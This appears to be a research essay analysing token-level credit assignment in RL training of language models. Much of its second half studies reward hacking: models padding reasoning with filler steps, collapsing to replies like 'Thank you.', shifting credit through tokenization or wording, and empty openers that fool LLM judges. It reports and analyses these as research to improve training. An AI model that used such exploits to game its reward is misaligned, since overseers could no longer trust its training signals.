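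Another invented example shows how attribution could rank two endings in the wrong order. A response has an opening, which scores 0.4 alone, and an ending. Ending $a$ scores 0.2 alone and 1.0 with the opening, while ending $b$ scores 0.5 alone and 0.9 with the opening. An ending's Shapley value is the average of its score alone and the amount it adds to the opening, which is 0.4 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. Ending $b$ gets more credit because it scores higher alone, even though the full response scores higher with $a$. A simple removal test would rank them correctly, because removing the ending lowers the full response's score by 0.6 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

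SCAR can also mix the Shapley values with the ordinary reward. In this example, the worse ending gets more reward than the better one if the weight on the Shapley values is above 0.5. Cao and Zhang set that weight to 0.8 in two of their tasks and 1.0 in the third.

RED avoids the difficulty because the rewards it assigns to earlier tokens add up to the score of the text so far minus the score of the prompt, and later tokens can't change either score. A token's reward-to-go is the final score minus the score of the text before it, and that earlier score acts as an ordinary baseline.

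The partial scores can therefore be quite wrong without biasing the update. In the earlier Canberra example, RED gave the full stop 0.4 for finishing the sentence. Any other token in its place would also have had its credit measured from the unfinished text's score of 0.6, so that score doesn't favour one token over another. A reward model that consistently favours finished sentences changes how noisy the credit is, but not its average direction. The same argument explains why RED tolerated so much random noise in its shares. Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that shaping by a potential leaves every token's advantage unchanged, and RED's partial scores are a potential.

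### Paying each token only its own share

P2T adds only a token's own reward to its credit, not the rewards that follow. The total reward given to earlier tokens therefore has no effect, but the bonus for a token's share of the influence can depend on which token the model chose. Suppose two candidate tokens lead to steps that both score 0.6, but one would have 40% of its step's influence and the other 2%. With the usual setting, their bonuses are 0.12 and 0.006, so training favours the more influential token even though both lead to the same score.

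Wu and colleagues divide by the total influence in the step, so the same token also gets a larger bonus when the step's other tokens have little influence. Some of the bonus may be deserved, since an influential token in a good step may well have made the step good.

### Multiplying credit by a token weight

Subtracting a baseline before dividing the reward would have prevented the reversal in the two-token example. Subtracting the average reward of 0.95 leaves +0.05 to divide between the tokens for response $a$ and −0.05 for response $b$. The last token then gets +0.015 for $a$ and −0.04 for $b$, which is the right order.

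Many methods for GRPO multiply the response's credit $R - b$ by a weight $w_t$ for each token. Hu and colleagues' method does this, as does *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces attention from the final answer back through the response and gives a larger weight to the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. When the weights are never negative, every token keeps the sign of the response's credit.

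Keeping that sign isn't enough to remove the bias. Consider a token that has no effect on the outcome, and suppose that once the token is chosen, its weight is unrelated to the outcome. The expected push at that point is

$$\bigl[V(s) - b\bigr]\;\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bar w(s,a)$$

where $\bar w(s,a)$ is the average weight of token $a$ after the text $s$. The bracket is the average credit of responses that begin with $s$. The sum is the gradient of the expected weight, with the weights themselves held fixed, and it points towards tokens with larger weights.

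Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time after a good set-up, 20% after a bad one, and half the time overall. After the set-up, it writes either "Therefore", which has a weight of 1.5, or "So", which has a weight of 0.5. The choice doesn't affect the answer. After the good set-up, the average credit is 0.45 for "Therefore" and 0.15 for "So", so training favours "Therefore". After the bad set-up, the average credits are −0.45 and −0.15, so training favours "So". The model learns to write heavily weighted words when a solution is going well and to avoid them when it is going badly.

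The bracket is zero at the first token of a response if $b$ equals the average reward for the prompt. At later tokens, the pushes in good and bad responses partly offset each other, so this bias is probably milder than the bias from attention shares used without a baseline. Those can push in the same direction in every response with a positive reward.

Weights can also favor the worse token when the choice affects success. Suppose two tokens lead to success 90% and 80% of the time, with a baseline of 0.5 and respective weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Their average credits are 0.20 and 0.45, so the worse token gets more credit. Using $V(s)$ as the baseline would prevent this, since the better token's average credit would be positive and the worse one's negative, but GRPO has only one baseline per prompt.

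A weight that depends only on the text so far multiplies the advantages of all candidate next tokens by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not which token the update favours.

### What CreditFilter's theory establishes

Entropy is fixed before the model draws its next token, so a weight based only on entropy would be safe. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the tokens of each finished response by entropy and gives each token the weight $2^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is its rank as a fraction of the response. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.10 for correct responses, whose weights never fall below 0.1, and to 0.14 for wrong ones.

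They justify these weights with the forking value, their term for the variance of the probability of success over the possible next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and lead to success 90% and 50% of the time, the forking value is 0.04. The forking value is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, here 0.5, which is easy to calculate from the model's probabilities. The second is half the average squared difference in success probability between two different tokens, here 0.08, which requires sampling many continuations to estimate.

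Zhao and colleagues proved that the expected forking values along a response add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the model's probability of solving the prompt. If that probability is 60%, the sum is 0.24. They also measured forking values in Qwen3-8B-Base by sampling continuations, and found that in correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total forking value. This supports concentrating credit on a few tokens.

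Their main theorem considers non-negative weights that depend only on the rank and on whether the answer was correct. The weight that minimizes the average squared error between the credit and the true advantage is proportional to the average forking value at that rank, adjusted for the chance of success at that point. Because the rank depends on later tokens, the proof assumes that, given the text so far and the outcome, the response's length and the number of later tokens with higher entropy provide no further information about the current token's advantage. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on the untrained model and found a clear departure from it only among the top 0.25% of tokens in correct responses.

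However, a small squared error doesn't guarantee an unbiased update. If a choice doesn't affect the outcome, every candidate's advantage is zero, so the assumption holds automatically. The candidates can still have different average weights if one leads to more predictable text than another. Moving a token from a rank of 0.05 to 0.10 in a correct response lowers its weight from 0.71 to 0.50. A single word rarely changes the uncertainty of that much of the later text, so the bias is probably small. The bias is probably larger for weights based on attribution, which can differ a lot between two candidate tokens at the same position.

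### Discounting, critics and normalization

The results for RED assume that later rewards count in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 tokens away counts for 37% of its value, and RED's partial scores no longer cancel. This leaves a small extra reward for writing text with high partial scores, equal to 1% of the partial score at each later step before discounting. A reward model that scores finished sentences higher would then encourage short sentences. Using $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the reward instead of the plain difference would restore the cancellation. Cao and Zhang avoid discounting, as do Chan and colleagues in their proof.

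PPO, the algorithm behind many of these methods, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward-to-go. When the critic's prediction for the text so far serves only as a baseline, no error in it biases what the model learns. But PPO usually also uses predictions in place of part of the later reward, to reduce noise. A prediction made after the new token depends on that token, so its errors can favour some tokens over others. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the usual way of doing this, also treats the discount factor as a setting that trades bias against noise.

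For RED, this means that the accuracy of the partial scores matters until the critic has learned to allow for them. If the critic still predicts zero everywhere, and its predictions replace all later rewards, each token's credit is just its RED share, including the −0.6 for "The capital is" in the Canberra example. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for algorithms that learn a value for every action: adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on the updates as using the potential for the initial values. Further training can therefore correct for a bad potential, as it can for bad initial values.

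A perfect critic doesn't help with the two-token example, because it learns to predict the distorted reward-to-go. It would predict 0.51 before the last token and leave $b$ with a credit of +0.21.

These guarantees are also a poor guide to how well training works in practice. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

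Normalizing weights within a response can make a token's weight depend on later tokens even when its raw score doesn't. *ARCA* (2026) makes its weights add up to 1, and *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes them average 1, which it describes as preserving the scale of the update and only redistributing credit among tokens. Suppose the first token of a response has a raw score of 2, and the raw scores of the later tokens add up to 8 in one continuation and 18 in another. If the weights must add up to 1, the first token's weight is 0.2 with the first continuation and 0.1 with the second.

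Dividing each response's update by its length, as RED's training procedure does, has a similar effect. A token in a 100-token response has ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. By the formula above, even with perfect attribution, this favours tokens that lead to short responses when results are good and to long ones when results are bad.

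## Does token-level credit reinforce a reward model's biases more precisely than uniform credit?

Faithful attribution can also do harm by reinforcing a reward model's biases. If a reward model adds points for "Great question!", faithful attribution gives that bonus to exactly those words, whereas uniform credit combines it with everything else that affected the score and gives every token the same credit.

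### How noise hides a small bias

Suppose the phrase adds 0.2 to the score, and the rest of the response makes the score vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1. Under uniform credit, the phrase's tokens receive the whole score minus a baseline. Averaged over $n$ responses that contain the phrase, that credit has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The bonus reaches two standard errors when

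$$\frac{0.2}{\sigma/\sqrt n} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{4\sigma^2}{0.2^2} = 100$$

If redistribution cuts the spread of the phrase's credit to 0.2, $n$ falls to 4.

Unlike a significance test, training changes the model after every batch. If the redistribution is unbiased (its errors don't depend on which token the model chose), the average push towards the phrase is the same under either kind of credit, but individual training runs scatter more widely around that average under uniform credit. With bell-shaped noise, after four responses containing the phrase, the overall push is away from the phrase in about 34% of runs under uniform credit and about 2% under token-level credit.

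When updates are less noisy, a developer can raise the learning rate to speed up learning. Optimizers such as Adam do part of this automatically, because they divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In an idealized case where one parameter controls only this phrase and each step uses one response, cutting the spread from 1 to 0.2 makes the average step about 3.6 times as large.

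Reducing the noise also makes real merits easier to detect, but it matters less for them. If a correct answer adds 1.0 to the score, then after 50 relevant responses its estimated effect under uniform credit is 7 standard errors from zero, while the phrase's is only 1.4. With the spread cut to 0.2, the phrase reaches 7 too. The noise in uniform credit therefore hides small effects more than large ones. If biases tend to be smaller than merits, removing the noise removes some protection against them, though it also uncovers small merits, such as a well-chosen example.

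The drop from 100 responses to 4 is close to a best case. RED credits a token with the final score minus the score of the text before it, so variation from the text after the phrase remains. If the variation is spread evenly along the response, a phrase at the start still needs 100 responses, one in the middle needs 50, and one 96% of the way through needs 4. RED should therefore speed up learning much more for a favoured closing line than for a favoured greeting. A good critic would do the same for ordinary training, since it also subtracts the earlier text's contribution to the score. P2T credits each token with only its own share, which removes the later variation too but introduces the bias described in the previous section.

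Unbiased token-level credit changes how fast and by what path a model learns a reward model's bias, but not which policy is best under the training objective. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the model and its starting version. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales. If a phrase initially appears in 10% of responses and always adds 0.2 to the reward, its frequency under the best policy is 23% for $\lambda = 0.2$ and 86% for $\lambda = 0.05$. *RREDCoT* (2026), like Chan and colleagues, treats preserving the total reward as a condition for keeping the same best policy. When the reward model is biased, however, that policy exploits the bias.

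### Four combinations of attribution and reward model

Whether token-level credit helps or harms depends on the attribution and the reward model together.

| Attribution | Reward model | Expected effect compared with uniform credit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Sound | The model learns real merits with less noise |
| Faithful | Biased | The model learns merits and biases with less noise |
| Unfaithful | Sound | The model may learn a habit that the reward model never favoured |
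| Unfaithful | Biased | The errors may blur the bias, strengthen it or add another |

The last row covers very different outcomes. In the Canberra example, the reward model added 0.1 for the greeting, but the attention shares gave it 0.3, which would triple the bonus. An attribution that moved the greeting's 0.1 to "Canberra" would hide the bias. One that gave 0.4 to every full stop might teach the model to write short sentences, even though the reward model didn't score them higher. So if token-level credit made reward hacking worse in an experiment, that wouldn't show that the attribution was faithful.

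Some methods can reinforce a bias beyond what the scores justify. Hu and colleagues weight each token by how much the reward model's gradient predicts that the coming update will raise the score. With $T$ tokens and a response-level credit $A$, token $t$ receives

$$c_t = A \cdot T \cdot \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

where $d_t$ measures how far making the token more likely should raise the reward, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Take a four-token response with $\tau = 1$, and suppose $d_t$ is 0.7 for a greeting and 0 for the other tokens. If $A = 1$, the greeting's credit is 1.61. If $A = -1$, it is only −0.57.

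A greeting that appears equally often in good and bad responses would then get an average credit of +0.52, compared with zero under uniform credit. The reward model's gradient acts as a second source of reward, which helps if it points to a real merit. But if it reflects a bias toward greetings, training reinforces them even when the final scores don't favor them. This example applies the formula to invented numbers and assumes that the gradient is the same in good and bad responses.

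### Biases in single words

How much this matters depends on whether reward models are biased for or against particular words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000.

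The results varied greatly, even between models from the same developer. One model's top-ranked words included "LOVE", and another's included "freedom". The second model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals", which scored −11.3. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses that reward models are trained on. A faithful attribution would turn this bias into negative credit assigned precisely to the word, whatever the sentence was about.

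Small differences in form also changed the scores. The first model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "Love" at 4.28. The 0.28 gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the model's scores across tokens, the same ratio as in the noise calculation.

Common words tended to score higher. The association was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment. The association was then significant in two, five and eight models respectively, which makes the bias less consistent than the raw figures suggest. Even so, credit that favours common words could accurately reflect how the reward model scores them. The answers tested were single words, and a word may have a different effect inside a long response.

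OpenAI's models learned a bias of this kind in training. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

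The habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own outputs helped spread it. The account doesn't describe how training divided credit among tokens, so it isn't evidence for or against token-level credit. It does show that large training runs have enough samples to find a preference for a single word.

### When uniform credit is precise enough

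Some biases are so large that noise can't hide them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that act as answer checkers by comparing a response with a reference answer. They submitted responses with no content at all. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judges wrongly accepted them at these rates:

| Whole response | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | LLaMA3-70B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
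|---|---|---|---|
| A colon | 49.2 | 77.2 | 4.7 |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0 | 73.0 | 28.9 |
| "Solution" | 69.2 | 69.6 | 22.2 |

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had begun to write only openers like these, and its responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, produced one verdict per response, so the collapse occurred without token-level attribution.

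This follows from the noise formula. If genuine attempts passed 30% of the time and "Thought process:" passed 67% of the time, the gap would be 0.37 and the standard deviation about 0.47, so six or seven responses would reach two standard errors. Token-level credit could hardly make such a large bias much worse. Its extra precision matters most for biases that are small compared with the ordinary variation in scores.

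### Biases that no single token carries

Precise credit also requires a bias that is tied to particular tokens. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the stylistic features that reward models can favour. *SteerRM* (2026) measures format bias as the difference in score between a response in Markdown (a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and bold text) and the same content in plain text. A faithful attribution could assign either bias to a few symbols. It could also assign a bias against hedging to the phrase that Fein and colleagues put in front of correct answers. The model would then quickly learn to omit just that phrase, and would sound more certain than it should.

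*AutoRule* (2025) cites earlier work in which training for length alone did about as well as training with a learned reward model. Length bias is different, though, because no particular token makes a response long. If a reward model adds 0.2 for an extra 100 tokens, removing any one of them lowers the reward by about 0.002, so a faithful attribution is close to uniform. Length depends on whether the model stops or continues, and removing tokens from a finished response doesn't test that decision.

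The direction of the length bias also depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave them lower scores. As a result, some short wrong answers scored higher than long correct ones.

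Other preferences are even harder to attribute to particular words. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, checked them with altered responses, and identified six likely biases, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Fein and colleagues found that flattery and resemblance to a particular language model's style resisted a correction that worked for length and hedging. Token-level credit has less of an advantage over uniform credit when a preference is spread over the whole text, as these are.

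A reward model can also give little weight to the question. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a standard set of human preferences about dialogue, then deleted part of the conversation before the response. Deleting 90% of this context lowered the model's accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%. When they changed the context in hand-made examples so that a good response no longer fitted it, the response's score stayed fairly high.

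These are removal tests, so they show what the reward model relied on without our having to interpret attention. A faithful attribution of such a model's reward would credit words that usually appear in good responses, whether or not they answer the question. Uniform credit would reinforce the same words on average, but with more noise.

Attention might add its own errors. In the last four layers of their model, Dou and colleagues found that about 60% of the attention went to the markers before and after the context, and only 20% to the response. If the split in the last layer alone were similar, Attention Based Credit would multiply every weight in the response by five when it rescaled them.

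### Could token-level credit reduce reward hacking?

Uniform credit rewards mistakes in otherwise good responses. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that is correct except for the column it selects. Because the query scores well on the other rewards, uniform credit reinforces all of it, including the wrong column. The paper's method runs the model over the same response twice, with and without the information that one checker uses, and gives more of that checker's credit to tokens whose probabilities change. A penalty for the wrong result then falls mainly on the column's name. Uniform credit would also correct the mistake, but more slowly.

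Some evidence suggests that the extra speed reflects real gains in ability. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Ordinary GRPO raised its average accuracy by 1.6 points, and GRPO with P2T raised it by 8.4. Across five text-only settings, P2T's advantage over GRPO was 4.0 to 12.2 points on competition problems, but 0.6 to 5.8 on an easier benchmark. Accuracy depends on correct answers, not the reward model's scores, so a bias towards certain phrases couldn't produce these gains. However, the gains include the benefit of the step scores, and mathematics offers less room for stylistic biases than open-ended conversation.

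Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that uniform credit itself encourages reward hacking. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response and the critic is inaccurate, nearly all of the response's tokens receive credit of the same sign. They conclude that a few tokens or patterns that strongly influence the reward model can dominate training.

The inference from shared signs to domination is weak. Shared signs mean that uniform credit doesn't distinguish an influential phrase from its neighbours within a response. The phrase stands out only across many responses, because those that contain it tend to score higher. A faithful token-level method would single it out sooner. Chen and colleagues partly concede this, since they also warn that very fine-grained credit can "amplify spurious correlations and local artifacts".

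To solve this, they first divide the reward among sentences. They delete up to three content words from each sentence, one at a time, and use the changes in score to estimate the sentence's share. A small network then makes limited adjustments to individual tokens. In the noise calculation, this method falls between uniform and token-level credit. If a response has five sentences that contribute equally and independently to the variation, the spread within one sentence is 0.45, and a phrase worth 0.2 needs about 20 responses, compared with 100 under uniform credit and 4 under token-level credit. The rest of the sentence still shares the phrase's credit, so the credit is equally imprecise whether the phrase reflects a bias or a merit.

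When Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, the average KL divergence from the starting model late in training was 0.0052 with standard training, 0.0062 with sentence-level credit and 0.0090 with token-level credit alone. Token-level credit also ended with a higher reward than standard training. That could mean more reward hacking or more learning in the same number of steps. Chen and colleagues state that dividing the reward can't correct a biased reward model, and that their method may pass on the reward model's errors.

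Chan and colleagues give a similar warning about Attention Based Credit. They see a "real risk" that a language model will over-fit to the reward model, and reason that a method designed to optimize the reward better could make this worse. They found no more over-optimization than with standard training, but say they had "not explored this fully".

Faster training is not necessarily harmful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) describes how training against a reward model usually improves quality at first, then reduces it as the language model exploits the reward model's flaws, for example by becoming repetitive or overcautious. If token-level credit leads to the same changes in half the steps, a developer can stop training then and get the same model. Token-level credit is worse only if, at a given reward, the model has learned more of the reward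 model's biases than it would have with uniform credit.

### The comparison that would decide

Comparing two models after the same number of training steps can't separate a method's speed from its effect on bias, because the faster method will have optimized further against the reward model. A better experiment would train with uniform and token-level credit from the same starting model, using the same reward model, and save many checkpoints from each run. Independent judges would then compare checkpoints with equal reward-model scores or equal KL divergence from the starting model.

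If token-level credit only makes training faster, versions with the same score should be equally good. If it favours the reward model's biases, the version trained with it should be worse, because more of its score would come from features the judges don't value. If it favours merits, the version trained with it should be better.

Chan and colleagues came close to testing this. Attention Based Credit earned more reward than standard training at almost every KL divergence. But the reward came from the reward model that both methods were trained against, so the gain could reflect either better writing or better exploitation of that model.

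The judge also has to be independent of the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models seem to inherit biases from the language models they are built on. Chen and colleagues trained with a Gemma-based reward model, and one of their main evaluators was a larger model from the same family. That evaluator may share some of the biases that training exploited, so their additional tests with Qwen-based evaluators are more informative.

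Matching models on KL divergence also has a weakness, because a verbal habit adds very little to the divergence. If training makes a phrase certain when it previously had a probability of 10%, the divergence of the whole response rises by $\ln 10$, or 2.3. In a response of 200 tokens, that is about 0.01 per token. Two models could therefore be equally far from the starting model even if one opens every answer with "Great question!" and the other has improved its explanations.

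Experimenters could avoid this by planting a known bias. They would add 0.2 to the score whenever a chosen phrase appears and count how often the phrase occurs in the matched versions. To test the effect of faithfulness, they could train a third version in which they assign the phrase's 0.2 to other tokens.

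## What new forms of reward hacking could redistribution allow?

A language model can exploit a biased reward model even without redistribution. Redistribution adds another way to hack the reward, because each token's credit then depends on how the reward is divided as well as on the score, and the model's own text influences both. Two surveys describe the general problem. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit, and that a single reward at the end is harder to hack because it has fewer degrees of freedom. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists credit assignment bias among the causes of reward hacking in reasoning models.

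The language model doesn't need to understand how its training works. If a phrase happens to attract extra credit, training makes the phrase more likely, and after enough repetitions it becomes a habit. There are at least five ways this could happen:

| What the model would learn to do | What permits it | Does a fixed total block it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write extra steps that each earn a reward | Partial rewards add up without limit | Only the unlimited gain | Observed with process reward models |
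| Write late text that draws credit away from earlier text | Shares depend on the finished response | No | Derived |
| Change how the text splits into tokens or steps | Shares depend on the units | No | Observed for steps with process rewards, derived for tokens |
| Choose wording that moves the attribution but not the score | Attributions can be sensitive to small changes | No | Observed in image classifiers |
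| Make its reasoning look influential | The attribution is itself a reward | No, because this reward comes on top | Dependence on length measured |

The first and last habits raise the total reward. With the other three, the total can stay the same or fall while certain tokens gain credit, so a developer who watches only the average reward would see nothing suspicious.

### Collecting more partial rewards

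The best evidence comes from process reward models, although they score steps directly rather than redistributing a single reward. When training adds up these scores, the total grows with the number of steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct answer plus a process reward of up to 1 for each step. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 despite containing no mathematics. Later steps shrank to a word or two and scored as little as 0.12, but still added to the total. The response earned 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps. After one pass through the training data, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen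 from 24.90% to 11.16%. A model rewarded only for correct answers reached 30.58%.

Two common remedies, penalizing each step and averaging the rewards over the steps, didn't reliably stop padding from increasing the reward. Gao and colleagues added meaningless or repeated steps to a genuine solution and compared the rewards. The padded versions could earn more than the original even with a penalty for each step. Averaging also failed when the padding repeated the solution's last sentence often enough.

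Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed that adding up step scores can also teach a model to plan without solving the problem. Training credited each step with the sum of the process reward model's scores from that step onwards. In their example, the reward model gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to the steps of an incorrect solution. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

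Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and the steps after it receive zero. Training stayed stable for over 200 training steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3%. But at training step 270, the number of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. The model had begun to respond with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

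Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't depend on whether anything follows. Using the minimum probably contributes too, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it, which favours stopping early. With PURE, rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%.

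Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with another kind of partial credit in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, where they trained a model to operate workplace websites. Their reward compared the model's action with a reference action, without estimating which tokens had contributed to the outcome. When actions earned credit for textual similarity to the reference, the average reward quickly reached about 0.6, then became unstable as responses shrank to almost nothing. The model was repeating the most common action in its prompts, a click on one particular element. In another version, the action's name had to match exactly and only its parameters earned similarity credit, and the model kept writing actions after the marker that should have ended its answer. These results are a warning about partial credit in general, but they don't show what errors in attribution would do.

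P2T is the redistribution method closest to these designs because it also uses step scores. It doesn't add them up, so an extra step can't raise the credit of the text before it. But the extra step's own tokens still receive its score, which could favour safe steps such as restating the question. The accuracy gains Wu and colleagues reported suggest that this effect didn't dominate their training.

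### What a fixed total achieves

If the shares must add up to the original reward, adding filler steps can't increase the total. Gao and colleagues set a similar limit on process rewards with a method called Delta. It gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and rewards the last step only for a correct answer. Suppose the steps before the last score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They receive 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. If the model inserts a filler step that scores 0.95 before the last step, the rewards become 0.1, 0.1, −0.25 and 0.95, which still add up to 0.9.

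However, the penalty for the filler falls on the step before it, which the model has already written, so an algorithm that credits tokens with their reward-to-go doesn't count that penalty against the filler. When the model chooses what to write next, the filler earns 0.95 plus the reward for the answer, while the last step earns only the reward for the answer. This follows from the theorem that Gao and colleagues prove about Delta. They set the reward for a correct answer at 5, so the filler has the higher reward-to-go unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 19 percentage points.

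Delta kept training stable and reached 30.68% on MATH. A second method, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. No step can then earn a positive reward, so the model gains nothing by adding filler instead of finishing. Using both methods gave the best result in the comparison, 31.44%, but the differences are too small to show that removing the advantage of filler was the reason.

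A fixed total therefore prevents a model from accumulating unlimited reward, but it can still leave an incentive to pad, as in the earlier example of rambling with equal shares. It also doesn't stop a model from shifting credit between tokens. RED has a stronger safeguard because later text can't change the rewards of earlier tokens, however it is worded or tokenized. This blocks the next three exploits as long as training counts later rewards in full.

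### Drawing credit towards later text

Attention Based Credit can shift credit from earlier text to late text, as in the two-token example. When rewards are positive, a model could therefore learn to end its responses with whatever the reward model's last layer attends to most. Depending on the reward model, that might be extra line breaks or a string of short sentences.

The opposite habit, leaving attention on earlier text when the reward is negative, would be harder to learn because the model chooses its tokens before it receives the reward. The model could still learn it when the prompt or the text so far makes a low score predictable, as with a type of request it usually handles badly. Both habits follow from the arithmetic of reward-to-go, but no published training run appears to have shown either.

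A model could similarly exploit position. *GRAIL* (2026) weights credit by the gradient of the model's loss on the final answer, and its weights peak in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. It suggests this is because every later token can attend to the opening premises, and the closing tokens come directly before the answer. The model can change how far through the reasoning a token falls by writing more or less after it, whereas a bonus for a fixed position, such as the tenth token, is harmless. When the response's credit is positive, a conclusion could gain weight if the model stops soon after it, and lose weight if the model goes on to check its work.

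One way to stop a model from shifting blame is to penalize every token in a bad response equally. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It redistributes credit only in good responses, where tokens that depend more on the image and the question get more, with weights that average 1.

This prevents one kind of reward hacking but allows another. Suppose a token has no effect on the outcome, appears equally often in good and bad responses, and has a weight of 1.5. If the responses' credits are +1 and −1, the token receives +1.5 in good responses, where the weight applies, and −1 in bad ones, where the penalty is uniform. Its average credit is +0.25, whereas it would be zero if the weight applied to both. The uniform penalty therefore steadily pushes the model towards heavily weighted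 tokens. That may be welcome if the weight measures real use of the image, but it would also reinforce anything that only appears to depend on the image.

### Changing how the text splits

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can often split the same word in several ways. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, give the example of "indivisible", and note that "but" can correspond to different tokens depending on spaces, capitals and punctuation. In their analysis, a token's credit is the change it makes to the model's chance of success. Splitting a step differently changes the number and size of the credits, but they always add up to the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it.

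He and Li treat this as a reason to measure the value of whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. Whether a model could exploit it depends on the method. A model can't exploit it under uniform credit, because a word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so giving each token the same credit produces the same total push towards the word however it is split into tokens.

Methods that turn attributions into positive shares don't have this protection. Suppose a response has ten tokens with equal contributions, and a softmax gives each a tenth of the reward. If the sixth token is a whole word, and the model instead writes that word as four tokens, the response has 13 tokens. If all 13 still contribute about equally, the four tokens together receive 4/13 of the reward, or 0.31 instead of 0.10. The reward-to-go at the start of the word rises from 0.50 to 0.62, although the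 text is identical.

Another reason P2T could respond to splitting is that it ignores the signs of influences. Suppose the rest of a step has a total absolute influence of 0.4. A word with an influence of +0.1 then has a share of 0.20. If the word splits into two tokens with influences of +0.5 and −0.4, their net influence is still +0.1, but their combined share is 0.69.

These exploits work only if the reward model receives the text as the language model split it. If it receives plain text and splits it again, "indivisible" becomes the same tokens however the language model split it. The language model could still use longer or rarer words, or unusual capitals and hyphens, since these tend to split into more tokens.

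Researchers have seen a model change how its responses were divided into larger units, such as steps. In one version of their training, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.5, a response with ten steps gets −0.5 and a response with one step gets +0.4. The model learned to write everything as a single, extremely long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps. A baseline calculated per token and divided by the maximum length avoided the problem. SCAR may have a related weakness when it divides responses into sentences, because a model can change those units with punctuation, and Owen values depend on how the units are grouped.

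### Moving the attribution but not the score

Two inputs can receive almost the same score but very different attributions. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made barely visible changes to images. The classifier gave the same label, but the maps of which pixels mattered changed substantially. The classifier stayed fixed, as a reward model usually does during reinforcement learning.

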